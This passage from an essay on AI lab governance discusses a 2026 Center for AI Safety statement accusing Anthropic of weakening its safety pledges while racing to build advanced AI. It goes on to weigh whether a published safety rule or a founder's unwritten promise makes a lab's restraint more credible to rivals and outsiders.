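On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), including Oliver Hart, the economist who helped develop the theory of amoral drift.

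*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' specific complaints include the loss of the pause. The word "quietly" is unfair here, because Anthropic announced the new policy publicly and explained why its commitments had changed. The charge of racing is harder to answer. Anthropic could reply that a careful lab has to stay in front to have any influence, but a lab with high enmity would say the same. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories all recognised the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

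The statement is weak evidence that a pause by one lab alone would have helped. Its signatories include both Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and people who want all frontier development to stop. They could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved without agreeing on what the company should have done.

### A founder's word or a published rule

Restraint influences rivals only if they believe it will last. Birch chose a safety level of 0.7 because it knew Ash wouldn't speed up again. A published rule gives rivals, staff and journalists something to check, and a lab that breaks it damages its reputation. But the company that writes a rule can usually rewrite it. Anthropic's pause lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change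 as more flexible than tying the company to the mast, but a binding commitment is useful because the company can't abandon it when it most wants to. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders had decided no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

A founder's unwritten promise avoids some of these problems. Staff can't argue about its wording, and a founder with most of the votes can keep it when investors would make an ordinary chief executive break it. But the same votes let the founder abandon it at any time. Zuckerberg has twice reversed Meta's policy on open models, and Sutskever has wavered on his plan to build superintelligence before releasing any products. Outsiders also can't tell whether a founder has broken an unwritten promise.

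For most purposes a published rule is more credible, even if the lab can amend it, because outsiders can see the amendment. Williams and Freund could compare Anthropic's old and new policies line by line, and nobody can do that with SSI's promise to keep safety ahead. Founder control adds credibility if the founder publishes the rule first and then uses the votes to defend it against investors. To reassure people who fear that the founder's resolve will weaken, someone else must also be able to enforce the rule, such as a trust whose consent the lab needs to change it. A founder who agreed to that would give up some of the control that was supposed to make the restraint possible.
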